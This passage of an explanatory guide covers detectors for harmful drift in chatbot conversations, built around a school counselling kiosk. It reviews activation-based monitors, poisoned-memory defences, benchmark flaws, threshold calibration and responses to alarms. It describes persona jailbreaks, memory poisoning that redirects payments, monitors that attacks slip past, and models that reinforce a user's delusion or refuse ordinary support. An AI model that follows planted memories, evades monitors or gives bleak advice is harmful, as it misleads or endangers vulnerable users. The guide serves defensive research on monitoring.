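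The kiosk's detector should therefore score the replies. If the pupil's six messages have risks of 0.08, 0.10, 0.09, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.09, and the normal level is 0.10, the running total never exceeds 0.11. If a judge instead scores the replies for discouraging the pupil from seeking help, and gives the scores in the first table, the alarm goes off on turn 5. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers another possible score, a measurement of the model's internal activity that often drifts in conversations about therapy and philosophy but stays mostly stable in coding.

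A reply score is useful only if it measures what is getting worse. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested CUSUM and other detectors on conversations that went wrong without an attacker. In each 100-turn conversation, the user kept updating a record such as a warehouse inventory and asked questions with exact answers. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in the last twenty. The logical coherence of its replies fell only from 0.54 to 0.47, and its repeated answers to the same question became slightly more alike. A general measure of quality would similarly miss a kiosk's bleak advice if that advice were fluent, coherent and consistent.

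Şenol also found that accuracy began to fall within the first few turns. A detector that learns the normal level from the start of a conversation would therefore treat part of the decline as normal. The school should instead take the normal level from other conversations, such as the story-free ones in its paired test.

Even with a good score, one conversation contains limited evidence. Suppose a judge marks each reply as good or bad, and the detector averages the last *W* turns of *m* conversations. If the share of good replies falls from *p*₀ to *p*₁, Şenol shows that the drop must be at least

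(1.645 σ₀ + 0.84 σ₁) / √(*mW*), where σᵢ = √[*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)],

for the detector to have an 80% chance of noticing it with a 5% false-alarm rate. If 80% of replies are normally good and *W* is 20, the smallest such drop is 24 percentage points for one conversation, 10 for six and 5 for eighteen. These figures are for a single check. A detector that checks after every turn has more chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs a stricter threshold, and the smallest drop for one conversation rises to about 38 points. Graded scores contain more information than good-or-bad marks, so a real detector might do somewhat better.

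Combining conversations is therefore a good way for the school to tell whether the kiosk is getting worse in general, for example after a change of model, but it doesn't identify which pupil is getting bad advice. To find that pupil, the school has to either rely on the total from a single conversation, which will reliably catch only large changes, or have a judge check every reply.

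## Detectors that read the model's internal state or trace its memory

A judge that reads replies can't raise an alarm until the model has started to write something bad. Some detectors, such as SafeDream and the first stage of Anthropic's newest classifiers, instead read the numbers a model computes while it works. Others identify which item in a model's memory is changing its behaviour.

### Measuring distance from the default character

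*The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026, treats a chatbot as a model playing a character. Training teaches the model to play a helpful assistant by default, but it can play many other characters, and a conversation can pull it towards one of them. The researchers looked for a direction in the model's activations, or hidden states, that tracks this shift.

They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and found the direction in four steps:

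1. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, and wrote five instructions for playing each one.
2. Under each instruction, the model answered the same 240 questions, for example about people who take credit for others' work. This produced 1,200 replies per role.
3. GPT-4.1-mini picked out the replies in which the model had fully taken on the role. The researchers averaged the activations over these replies to get one list of numbers, **r**ₖ, for each role *k*.
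4. They averaged the activations over replies in which the model behaved normally to get **a**, then subtracted the average role:

**v** = **a** − average of **r**ₖ.

The direction **v** is the Assistant Axis. To place a reply on it, the researchers average the activations over the reply's tokens to get **h**, then project **h** onto the axis. If **v** is scaled to length 1, the projection is **h** · **v**, and a higher value means the model is closer to its default character. For example, if **v** = (0.6, 0.8) and **h** = (3, 1), the projection is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Real activations have thousands of numbers instead of two.

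There is good evidence that the axis captures something real. In all three models, the roles differed mainly along nearly the same dimension, with characters such as ghosts and bards at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other, and the axis points in much the same direction. Pushing the activations along the axis also changed the models' behaviour. Qwen stopped describing itself as a language model and claimed to have been born in São Paulo when it was pushed away from the assistant end. Pushing the models towards that end made them give fewer harmful replies to jailbreaks that assign them a character.

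### Which conversations move the model

The researchers then had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with the three models being tested. The tested models stayed within their normal range in coding and writing conversations, but all three drifted well outside it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user.

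The average projection fell over the course of these conversations, which looks like a cumulative effect. But the meaning of each user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), and only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved from the previous reply.

So the drift may largely be a response to the latest message. A model may be far from its default on turn 12 because the user has just described a painful experience, and it might return if the user asked for help with a spreadsheet. One of the paper's case studies fits this explanation. Qwen moved far from the assistant end after a jailbreak told it to play a broker of insider information. After several ordinary how-to questions, it was back in the normal range, and it then refused a request for help with a fake passport about half the time.

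The regression can't establish whether the drift comes from the latest message or builds up over the conversation. Messages in therapy-like conversations differ from messages about code, so a message that revealed only the topic could predict the position well even if the drift had built up over ten turns. The latest message also depends on the conversation before it, as the researchers point out. A paired test would help by comparing the projections when the model receives the same last message with and without the earlier conversation.

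If the latest message has most of the effect, the school's kiosk would gain little from adding up projections across turns, and starting a new chat wouldn't help a pupil who is still upset.

### Far from the default isn't always harmful

The researchers tested whether distance from the default leads to harm by having the models play a role on the first turn, then asking a harmful question on the second, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. They paired each of 2,750 openings with 440 harmful questions. The correlation between a model's distance on the first turn and its rate of harmful replies on the second was 0.39 to 0.52. Distance therefore explains only about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate (the square of the correlation).

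Much of the rest depends on which character the model is playing. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful replies. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies, so a normal projection is better evidence of safety than an unusual one is of harm.

Even that reassurance applies only to openly harmful requests. A model could tell a pupil to stop expecting help in its usual calm, methodical voice, and the projection might barely change. Vulnerable disclosures, however, are among the messages that move models furthest from the default, so an alarm based on coding chats might go off in most of the kiosk's conversations, including helpful ones. The researchers suggest using the projection as a live monitor but leave that to future work, so it has no measured true-positive or false-positive rate yet.

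### Capping the drift

The researchers also used the axis to change the model's behaviour directly. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum projection *τ* and corrects any activation that falls below it:

**h** ← **h** − **v** · min(**h** · **v** − *τ*, 0).

In the earlier example, the projection is 2.6. If *τ* is 4, the minimum is −1.4, so the formula adds 1.4 × **v**, or (0.84, 1.12), to **h**. The result is (3.84, 2.12), whose projection is 4. If the original projection had been 5, the minimum would have been 0 and **h** would have stayed the same.

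Capping eight layers of Qwen and sixteen of Llama cut harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no measurable loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. But these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models before capping, so a 60% cut would still leave success rates of 26% to 35%. The researchers also chose the best of many settings using the same kinds of test, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

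The best value of *τ* was close to the average projection of an ordinary assistant reply. Roughly half of ordinary replies would therefore fall below it, so capping would regularly adjust the model even when nothing is wrong. The same value would be useless as an alarm threshold because it would flag all of those replies.

The evidence on drift over a conversation comes from three simulated chats, which the researchers replayed with capping and the same user messages. In one, a user came to believe they were uncovering a theory of AI consciousness, and Qwen called them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it hedged and stopped reinforcing the delusion. In the other two, users were cutting themselves off from other people, and the capped models encouraged them to seek human contact. These kinds of failure matter most for a counselling product, but three replays are too few to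 estimate how often capping would prevent them. The same comparison would be worth running on a few hundred conversations.

Like SafeDream, capping needs access to the model's internals. Nobody knows yet how well it would work on the strongest models. The researchers tested it on three much weaker models, without step-by-step reasoning.

### A formula for when a model tips

The Assistant Axis is a general measure, so it can miss a specific harm like bleak advice. A product team can instead build a direction from examples of the good and bad output it cares about. Johnson and Huo (2026) do this in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, and also claim that their formula predicts when a model will switch from one kind of output to the other. According to Live Science's *Physicists develop early warning system*, the study appeared in the journal *Patterns* in October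 2026.

Such a prediction is possible only if the switch doesn't depend entirely on random word choice. Huo and Johnson (2026) point out in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* that models switch even when they always pick the most likely token, so randomness can't be the whole explanation.

The method starts with six phrases that express a good answer, such as "The Earth is round", and six that express a bad one, such as "The Earth is flat". Averaging the model's activations for each set gives two lists of numbers, **B** for good and **D** for bad. Averaging them over the conversation so far gives a third, **C**. The formula then compares how well the conversation matches each kind of answer:

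*x* = **C** · (**D** − **B**).

There are three possible forecasts:

- If *x* is positive, the bad output comes immediately.
- If *x* is negative and **B** · **D** is greater than **B** · **B**, the model starts well and switches later.
- If *x* is negative and **B** · **D** is less than **B** · **B**, the model never switches.

The second forecast is surprising, because it means that good output can lead to bad output. In Johnson and Huo's simplified account, the model keeps adding whichever kind of phrase best matches the context. Each good phrase makes the context more like **B**. If **B** matches **D** even better than it matches itself, which can happen when **D** is a longer vector, enough good phrases will eventually tip the balance. The approximate number of good phrases before the switch is

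*n*\* = [**C** · (**D** − **B**)] / [**B** · (**B** − **D**)] × exp(**B** · (**C** − **B**)).

Suppose **B** = (1, 0), **D** = (1.1, 0.5) and **C** = (0.5, −0.8). Then *x* is 0.15 − 0.5 = −0.35, so the model starts with good phrases. But **B** · **D** is 1.1, which is larger than **B** · **B** at 1, so the model will switch to bad ones. The formula gives (−0.35 / −0.1) × exp(−0.5), or about 2.1, which rounds up to three good phrases before the first bad one. In a longer conversation, a detector could recalculate this after every turn.

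In their main test, Johnson and Huo asked seven models, with 124 million to 12 billion parameters, whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. The formula correctly predicted whether bad output would come immediately or later in 19 of 21 cases, or 18 of 19 excluding two borderline ones.

They compare this result with a coin toss, which is too easy a standard because most of the switches were immediate. Their earlier paper, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), includes a better comparison for six of the seven models. Always guessing "immediately" was right in 13 of 18 cases, and the formula was right in 16. The three-case advantage is encouraging but could easily be luck. The forecast also uses the first token of the model's actual answer, and the test checks only whether the switch is immediate or delayed,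 not exactly when it happens.

All seven models are also old text predictors, such as GPT-2, that were not trained to behave as safe assistants. Johnson and Huo argue that safety training can move **B** and **D** but can't remove the competition between them. Even if they are right, a product team needs to know where **B** and **D** lie in its own model. The companies behind the leading commercial chatbots don't release activations, so for those models Johnson and Huo could only compare general features of the formula with published tests of harmful replies.

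### The formula and real conversations

Johnson and Huo also tested their theory on the chat logs described earlier, from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They had published a first version of the formula in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025) eleven months before the study of these logs came out, so they couldn't have fitted the theory to that study.

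One study examined what predicted an undesirable reply in 207,443 chatbot messages. It used the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of such a reply change when a predictor goes up by one unit. The odds ratio was 4.7 for the share of earlier content that was undesirable and 2.7 for an undesirable user message just before the reply. For conversation length it was 1.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

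These results support the view that a conversation's content matters more than its length. But they don't test the formula, because the analysis used labels on the messages instead of the model's activations. A much simpler theory, that some conversations are about delusions throughout, also predicts that bad replies follow bad content. Johnson and Huo argue that the order of the three odds ratios rules out such explanations. However, an odds ratio depends on the units of its predictor, so the order alone is weak evidence.

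The result for length also conflicts with the replays by Moore and colleagues, in which GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour as the conversation history grew. The two studies used different models, and the replays kept the user's messages fixed. Length may therefore matter only for some models, so a team should test its own model.

In the earlier paper, Johnson and Huo found that the formula confuses statements with their negations, because "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with "The Earth is flat". This would matter in counselling, where a good counsellor often repeats a bleak thought to challenge it. "It isn't true that nobody will help you" could therefore score as bleak advice.

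Still, the basic idea is easy to try on an open model. The school could build **B** from good replies in its paired test and **D** from harmful ones, compute *x* for new conversations, and measure the AUROC of *x*. The good replies should include some that contradict bleak thoughts. The school could ignore *n*\*, since a score that separates good conversations from bad ones would be useful on its own. If a judge that reads the replies does just as well, the school doesn't need to read activations.

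### Finding the memory responsible

An alarm based on activations doesn't identify what caused the model's behaviour to shift. This is a practical problem for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools and often retrieve stored notes before each action. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) addresses it by estimating how much each retrieved memory is changing an agent's behaviour. It uses text instead of activations, so it also works with agents built on closed models.

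In one example, an agent that books flights retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious but is harmless. Another looks like a routine note but makes the agent send the payment to an attacker's address. A filter that judges each memory by its wording would probably flag the wrong one. The reliable way to find the harmful memory is a paired test, which reruns the task with one memory changed and checks whether the harm disappears. But this requires a new run for every memory, which is too slow while a customer is waiting.

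DriftGuard therefore does the paired tests in advance and trains a model to predict their results. At each step of a recorded task, a language model rewrites one memory to remove any suspected harmful instruction while keeping the useful facts. The agent then finishes the task from the same point with the original memory and with the rewritten one. The team records four things about the run with the rewritten memory:

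- whether the agent's next action changed;
- whether an attack that had succeeded now failed;
- whether a policy violation disappeared;
- whether a task that had failed now succeeded.

The team repeats each comparison three times and takes the majority result. It then trains a version of Qwen2.5-7B to estimate the probability of each of the four results. The model receives the task, the agent's history so far and the retrieved memories, but nothing that happens afterwards.

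In live use, a memory's risk is the highest of its four probabilities. If they are 0.12, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.05, the risk is 0.12. That exceeds a threshold of 0.08, so GPT-5.6 Sol would rewrite the memory before the agent acts. The team used thresholds between 0.03 and 0.09, which are low because few memories cause drift.

With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, DriftGuard had an AUROC of 0.94 on two sets of poisoned memories and 0.83 on a harder third set. Claude Opus 5, the best of the general models prompted to rank the memories, scored 0.80 and 0.85 on the first two sets and 0.73 on the third.

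The harder set shows why rewriting a flagged memory is better than shutting the agent down. Only about 4% of the set's memories cause drift, and DriftGuard catches 55% of them at a false-positive rate of 10%. Out of 1,000 memories, it would correctly flag about 23 and wrongly flag about 96. Rewriting 96 harmless memories is tolerable if the useful facts survive, but stopping the agent 96 times wouldn't be. However, when the team set the threshold so low that nearly every memory was rewritten, the agent completed far fewer tasks.

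The team then tested DriftGuard as a live defence against three kinds of memory attack on three sets of tasks. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the nine combinations, and the time DriftGuard added per task in a separate speed test.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20–77% | 12–60% | none |
| SMSR, which repeats the retrieval and the agent's run | 15–53% | 24–61% | 17.2 s |
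| A language model that inspects the memories | 9–20% | 39–62% | 8.5 s |
| A-MemGuard, an earlier memory defence | 7–14% | 43–64% | 6.2 s |
| DriftGuard | 3–6% | 53–77% | 1.5 s |

DriftGuard let through the fewest attacks and completed the most tasks in every combination. Rewriting the risky memories takes up about 80% of the time it adds, while scoring them is fast.

DriftGuard's AUROC on one set fell from 0.94 to 0.86 without the agent's history, and to 0.79 with the history shuffled. The same memory can be harmless at one step and dangerous at another, so a guardrail that checks each memory only once, when the product stores it, will miss some of the risk.

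### From poisoned notes to a pupil's history

Pan and colleagues tested only memories that attackers had planted, in agents that use tools. To adapt the method to the kiosk, the school would need to record only whether harmful advice disappears when the memory is changed, instead of the four results recorded originally. This should work well for a single stored profile, because Jain and colleagues found that one short profile can have a large effect.

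DriftGuard would work much less well if the model's memory contained thirty truthful notes about a pupil being bullied. Its training changes one memory at a time, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this misses interactions between memories. If any 29 of the notes are enough to keep the advice bleak, changing the remaining one has no effect, and the method will label all thirty harmless.

The school could test for this by removing notes in groups. Suppose the kiosk gives harmful advice in 24% of replies with all thirty notes, 23% with any one removed, 15% with a random ten removed and 7% with none left (all numbers invented). No single note is responsible, so searching for one would not help. The school would do better to limit how many notes the kiosk retrieves at once, then check that it still has the information it needs to help the pupil.

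## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the detector

A detector can reach an AUROC of 0.99 because it recognises harm, or because the harmful and harmless conversations in the test differ in some other way that is easier to detect. A product team has to find out which before choosing a threshold, because a threshold set on a flawed test can fail badly with real users.

### A perfect score from counting messages

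Mishra and colleagues found that the number of user messages perfectly separates the labels in a public collection of 1,800 conversations built from CoSafe. All 750 conversations labelled harmful have three user messages, and the other 1,050 have one. A program that only counts user messages therefore gets an AUROC of 1.0, while GPT-4o-mini, which read the full conversations, got 0.659. GPT-4o-mini probably did worse because many of the supposedly harmless conversations are direct attacks, so correctly flagging them lowers its score.

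The team's weighted sum of three signals had an AUROC of 0.9999 on the same data. One of those signals is distance from the opening topic, which is close to zero when a conversation has only one message, so the sum was largely measuring conversation length. The team then replaced the one-message conversations with 132 ordinary chats of three user messages each. The AUROC fell to 0.083, meaning the sum nearly always scored the ordinary chats higher than the attacks.

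CRA-Bench, the team's own benchmark, removes this shortcut. Its first version pairs 600 attacks with 600 harmless conversations on the same topics, all with eight user messages, so a detector can't use length or topic to tell them apart.

The benchmark still has the flaws described earlier. The team's small network partly learned the wording of the templates, and the names in the twins about historical figures confuse the disclosure signal. One user message appeared 200 times before the team reworded the templates, and the most common one still appeared 36 times afterwards. The benchmark is also too easy for guard models. Llama Guard 3-1B and Qwen3Guard both score almost perfectly, so it can't show which is better.

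The network had failed on two of the three original kinds of attack when the team left them out of training. To see whether more variety would help, the team expanded the benchmark to 2,000 conversations and five kinds of attack. In one of the new kinds, the user first gets the model to play an unrestricted character, and in the other, the user hides a harmful request among long harmless messages. The table shows the network's AUROC on each kind after it trained only on the other four.

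| Kind left out of training | Original network | Network trained to ignore the kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Split requests | 0.339 | 0.259 |
| Worn-down refusals | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Collected details | 0.418 | 0.511 |
| Playing a character | 0.745 | 0.705 |
| Hidden among harmless messages | 0.636 | 0.762 |
| Average | 0.628 | 0.647 |

Even these averages overstate performance, because the row for worn-down refusals raises them. Without that row, they are 0.53 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. More variety in training seems to help, since the original network averaged only 0.384 when trained on two kinds. But all five kinds are attacks, and the network would have even less information for detecting a sixth kind, bleak advice to a pupil who is telling the truth.

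### Harmless conversations have to be realistic

The harmless examples in a test matter as much as the harmful ones. Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested a detector that pairs a user's message with the reply "Sure" and computes how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. If the change resembles the one for known harmful prompts, the score is high.

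The first test used 537 human-written jailbreak conversations and 183 harmless ones that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote on topics such as cooking and travel. The detector's AUROC was 0.98, and the best threshold flagged 8.7% of the harmless conversations. With 2,000 real chats from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, the AUROC fell to 0.76 and the same threshold flagged 90.9% of them.

Some of those alarms were probably correct, because the team found jailbreak templates among the WildChat conversations and left them in. Length also explains part of the drop, since the artificial chats were shorter than the attacks, while the team matched the real chats to the attacks in length. Even so, a threshold that flags nine users in ten is unusable. The threshold also didn't transfer to another model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it flagged between 39% and 83% of the real chats, depending on how much of the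 conversation the detector read at once.

Mishra and colleagues found that thresholds that caught 90% of the attacks in the five-kind benchmark also flagged 80% of 1,000 ordinary chats with one version of their network and 100% with the other. They recommend first finding a threshold that almost no ordinary chat reaches, then measuring how many attacks it catches. With at most 1% of ordinary chats flagged, the first version caught 64% of attacks and the second caught all of them.

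The second result needs checking. The threshold for that version rose from 0.476 to 0.492, yet the detector caught 100% of attacks instead of 90%. Raising a threshold can't make a detector catch more of the same conversations, so either the two figures come from different conversations or one is wrong. The detector also goes from flagging everybody to flagging nobody within a gap of 0.016, which is uncomfortably small.

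A good test set includes harmless conversations that resemble the harmful ones. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) tests its detector on 76 innocent conversations that start like scams, such as a relative asking for money. The detector wrongly flagged five, or 6.6%. The paper calls this a realistic upper bound on the false alarm rate in real use, but with only 76 conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8% to 14.5%.

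The equivalent for the school's kiosk is a pupil who tells a distressing story and gets good advice. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes a similar comparison for misuse by pairing harmful conversations with versions in which the model refuses, which it counts as harmless. Several of the monitors almost never flagged the refusal itself, so nearly all their alarms on those versions came from the earlier text. If a detector flags the kiosk's good and bad replies to the same story equally often, it is detecting the pupil's distress rather than bad advice.

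### How many alarms are right

Even a detector with good rates can produce mostly false alarms when harm is rare. If a share *π* of conversations is harmful, and *t* and *f* are the true-positive and false-positive rates, the share of alarms that are right is

*πt* / [*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*].

Suppose a product has a million conversations, 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of the harmful ones. That gives 900 correct alarms. The number of false ones depends on the false-positive rate:

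| False-positive rate | Where the rate comes from | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | SafeDream, on its main test set | about 78,900 | 1.1% |
| 1.2% | Corll's phrase-matching formula | about 12,000 | 7.0% |
| 0.05% | Anthropic's final system, on real traffic | about 500 | 64% |

This comparison doesn't rank the systems, because they detect different things. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, target only weapons misuse, a much narrower category than bad advice. In this example, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09% for half the alarms to be correct.

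Published figures can hide this problem because test sets contain so many attacks. Corll reports that 81.5% of the formula's alarms were correct, but attacks made up 5.5% of that test set, 55 times the share in the example. Most of the 121 false alarms came from role-play, creative writing and ordinary discussion of what AI can do, so they would be hard to avoid with phrase matching.

The share of alarms that are correct should at least exceed the share of conversations that are harmful. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a cumulative-sum monitor failed this test. Of 6,000 conversations, 42% were successful jailbreaks, but only 37% of the monitor's alarms were correct, so flagging conversations at random would have been right more often. The attacks consisted of polite requests that added nothing to the monitor's running total.

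The kiosk's alarms would be correct more often than if 1 in 1,000 conversations were harmful, because about 146 of 10,000 conversations in the invented audit described earlier contained harmful replies. With a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 7.9%, the school would get about 131 correct alarms and 778 false ones, so 14% of alarms would be correct. At the same rates, the 100 longest conversations, 20 of which were harmful, would produce 18 correct alarms and about 6 false ones, so 74% would be correct. The school might therefore send alarms from long conversations to staff and handle the rest automatically.

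That comparison assumes the same false-positive rate at every length, which is optimistic if the detector checks every message. *PGuard* (2026), which presents a family of guardrails, reports that they intercepted an average of 3.7% to 5.1% of user messages and 2.3% to 2.8% of replies in real harmless text traffic, depending on the version. If errors were independent, a guardrail with a 3.7% false-positive rate per user message would interrupt 53% of harmless conversations with 20 user messages. Errors probably cluster in certain conversations, so the real figure would be lower. Even so, a team needs to know whether a false-positive rate is per message or per conversation.

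*PGuard* reports false-alarm rates of 6% to 15% for user messages on two sets of harmless prompts that look risky. Messages from distressed users may resemble these prompts more than they resemble average traffic.

Showing that a detector has a low false-positive rate takes many harmless test conversations. If the detector flags none of *n* such conversations, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/*n*. Zero false alarms in 120 conversations is therefore compatible with a rate of 2.5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations with no false alarms.

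### A threshold with a guarantee

Instead of choosing a threshold by eye, a team can calculate one that catches a chosen share of harmful conversations. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, do this for jailbreaks with conformal calibration, a statistical method that works with any score. Turned round so that a high score means danger, the method has three steps:

1. Collect *n* harmful conversations and mark the first harmful reply in each.
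2. Find each conversation's peak, the highest score it reaches up to and including that reply. Any threshold at or below the peak would have stopped the conversation in time, provided that the product scores each reply before showing it.
3. Rank the peaks from highest to lowest. To catch a share *γ* of harmful conversations, set the threshold at the peak whose rank is (*n* + 1)*γ*, rounded up.

Suppose a school has nine harmful conversations with peaks of 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.77, 0.71, 0.66, 0.58, 0.41 and 0.34, and wants to catch 80% of such conversations. The rank is (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-highest peak, 0.41.

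If a tenth harmful conversation comes from the same source, its peak score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The detector misses the conversation only if that score is one of the two lowest, so it has an 80% chance of stopping it. This probability doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or how good the detector is.

The method also needs a minimum number of harmful conversations to set the threshold: 9 to guarantee catching 90%, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer, the required rank is larger than *n*, and only a threshold that stops every conversation can guarantee the chosen rate.

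The 80% is an average over all the sets of nine conversations the school might have collected, so the threshold from any one set could catch far fewer than 80%. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the guaranteed rate held even with 15 calibration conversations, and 60 gave nearly the same results as 416.

The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so a useful result still needs a good score. The best versions of Conf-Guard often combined a guard model's verdict with the distance between a reply and its five nearest neighbours in a collection of harmless replies. That distance could suit the kiosk, because unusually bleak advice might stand out from the kiosk's normal replies even if no policy describes it.

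The table shows the share of attacks that still succeeded when each detector wrongly stopped 5% of harmless conversations. The model under attack had instructions to comply so that its refusals wouldn't hide the detector's misses.

| Attacks | Conf-Guard | Best of the existing guard models |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4.1 | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| Written by people, with real harmless chats | 47.2% | 56.2% |

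The large gap between artificial and human-written attacks is another reason to test on real conversations. The last row has a margin of error of about 11 points, so Conf-Guard's advantage there could be chance. When the model under attack had only its normal safety training, 19.8% of the human-written attacks succeeded. Detection was harder for input guardrails, which must decide before the model replies. In that role, Conf-Guard failed to stop about 60% of the human-written attacks at the first malicious message.

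### When the guarantee breaks

The guarantee assumes that new harmful conversations come from the same mix as the calibration set. This assumption, called exchangeability, means that shuffling the conversations wouldn't change their joint probability. Messages within one conversation can depend on each other in any way.

New kinds of attack break this assumption. Zhang and colleagues calibrated Conf-Guard on ten attack strategies and tested it on three others, including Crescendo. The promised rate still held in most cases, but not all. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) tests whether detectors raise an alarm after a stream switches to a source of attacks left out of calibration, while rarely raising one when nothing new has appeared. A team could use such an alarm to decide when to recalibrate.

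For the kiosk, harmful conversations are easiest to collect from the paired tests, but the tester wrote them, and real pupils will write differently. Those found in a random audit of the logs are closer to what pupils write. Even these become outdated when the school changes the model, because the new model's replies will get different scores.

The same ranking argument can limit false alarms instead. With 999 harmless conversations, setting the threshold just above their highest score keeps the chance of flagging a new harmless conversation at or below 0.1%. The school's logs contain plenty of harmless conversations, but they may also contain harmful ones. If 1.5% of the logged conversations are harmful, a sample of 999 will include about 15 of them, which will probably raise the threshold so far that the detector misses others like them. Before setting the threshold, people should read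 the highest-scoring conversations and remove the harmful ones.

With a single threshold, the school can guarantee either a true-positive rate or a false-positive rate this way, but the detector's quality determines the other rate.

### What should happen after an alarm

Mishra and colleagues recommend responding in steps. The product first warns the user and asks what they want, then adds obstacles such as confirmations, then switches to a stricter model, and ends the conversation only if the risk continues. This order makes sense when a user is steering the model towards forbidden help. When the model drifts without being steered, the user has done nothing wrong, so the first steps should correct the model.

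| Response | What it could fix | Cost to a distressed pupil after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Remind the model of its role, out of the pupil's sight | Advice that has moved away from the product's purpose | Almost none, though the tone may become stiffer |
| Ask a clarifying question | A misunderstanding about what the pupil means | A short delay, and perhaps a feeling of being questioned |
| Reset the context | Drift caused by earlier messages | The pupil has to repeat a painful story, and the model may forget a warning sign |
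| Switch to a stricter model | A model that drifts easily | A sudden change of voice, and more refusals |
| Send the conversation to staff | Harm that software can't judge | Loss of privacy, and fear of what the adults will do |
| End the chat | Any further harmful replies | The pupil may feel abandoned |

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that refusals can harm users. The researchers surveyed 53 people in the United States and interviewed 16, a mix of mental health professionals and people who use chatbots for support. One user mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt the chatbot was no longer on his side and worried about what would happen to the information. Another user felt ashamed when a refusal implied that she had raised something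 inappropriate.

Referring someone to a crisis line has drawbacks too. One user feared that calling would bring the police to her door. The professionals generally still preferred referrals, because they considered a chatbot's advice in a crisis too unpredictable. Another user, who lived ten minutes from a crisis centre, was angry when ChatGPT told him to get help but later decided it had been right.

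These accounts can't show how common such reactions are, because the sample was small and self-selected and the example refusals came mostly from online complaints. In the survey, users rated the effects of refusals at 3.64 on a seven-point scale and professionals at 4.07. Both ratings are close to neutral, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But in interviews, both groups agreed on some easy improvements. They wanted the chatbot to ask what the person meant before refusing, and to avoid blaming the person. Users also liked wording that attributed the limit to the system, such as saying it was still learning to talk about a topic.

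False alarms may also affect some people more than others. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, warns that detectors that look for unusual conversations may flag people with cognitive disabilities and people writing in a second language. It estimates that its seven layers of defence would together refuse 7.8% of legitimate queries, which it calls unacceptable for a public service. It therefore lets a single flag raise the risk score without blocking anything. This brings the estimate below 3%, assuming that only 30% of flagged queries are later blocked. Both estimates are calculated from published rates, and the real figure could be quite different.

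Base rates help determine which response to an alarm is reasonable. In the million-conversation example, a false-positive rate of 7.9% produces about 88 false alarms for every correct one. Adding unnecessary hidden reminders to 88 conversations is acceptable if it prevents one harmful reply, but ending 88 innocent conversations is not. Staff who took five minutes to read each flagged conversation would spend more than seven hours for each correct alarm. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, there is only about one false alarm for every two correct ones, so human review becomes practical.

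These ratios assume that the response works, which is far from certain. Reminders had modest effects in the tests by Dongre and colleagues, and if they fix only half of the harmful replies, the school sends 176 unnecessary reminders for each harmful reply they fix. Activation capping is another option for a school that runs an open model.

The kiosk might sensibly start by holding the suspicious reply and generating another from the pupil's latest message and a short factual summary of the conversation. A judge would then choose between the two replies, and the pupil would notice only a pause. The school would have to test this method, because a summary written by a model that has already drifted could carry the bleak outlook into the new reply. Signs that a pupil is in immediate danger should go to a trained person whatever the drift detector's score.

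### A checklist for accepting a detector

Before a detector acts on real conversations, the team should:

1. **Define the harm in writing.** Include examples of good replies to distressing messages, and label these as harmless.
2. **Try the shortcuts.** Score the test set by number of messages, number of words and topic alone. If any of these gets an AUROC well above 0.5, rebalance the set before testing the detector.
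3. **Use the product's own conversations.** The harmless ones should match the harmful ones in length and include many upset users who got good advice.
4. **Leave something out.** Keep one kind of harm, such as advice about family conflict, out of training and calibration, and report the result on it separately.
5. **Set the threshold on one set of conversations and measure it on another.** Report both rates per conversation, at the lengths that users actually reach.
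6. **Calculate the alarms per week.** Use the share of harmful conversations found in an audit, and check that staff can handle the total.
7. **Measure the detection lead.** Count missed conversations separately, so that they don't disappear from the average.
8. **Compare groups of users.** Check the false-positive rate for people writing in a second language and for people with disabilities that affect how they write.
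9. **Test the response as well as the alarm.** Continue the same flagged conversations with and without it, and have people rate the replies without knowing which is which.
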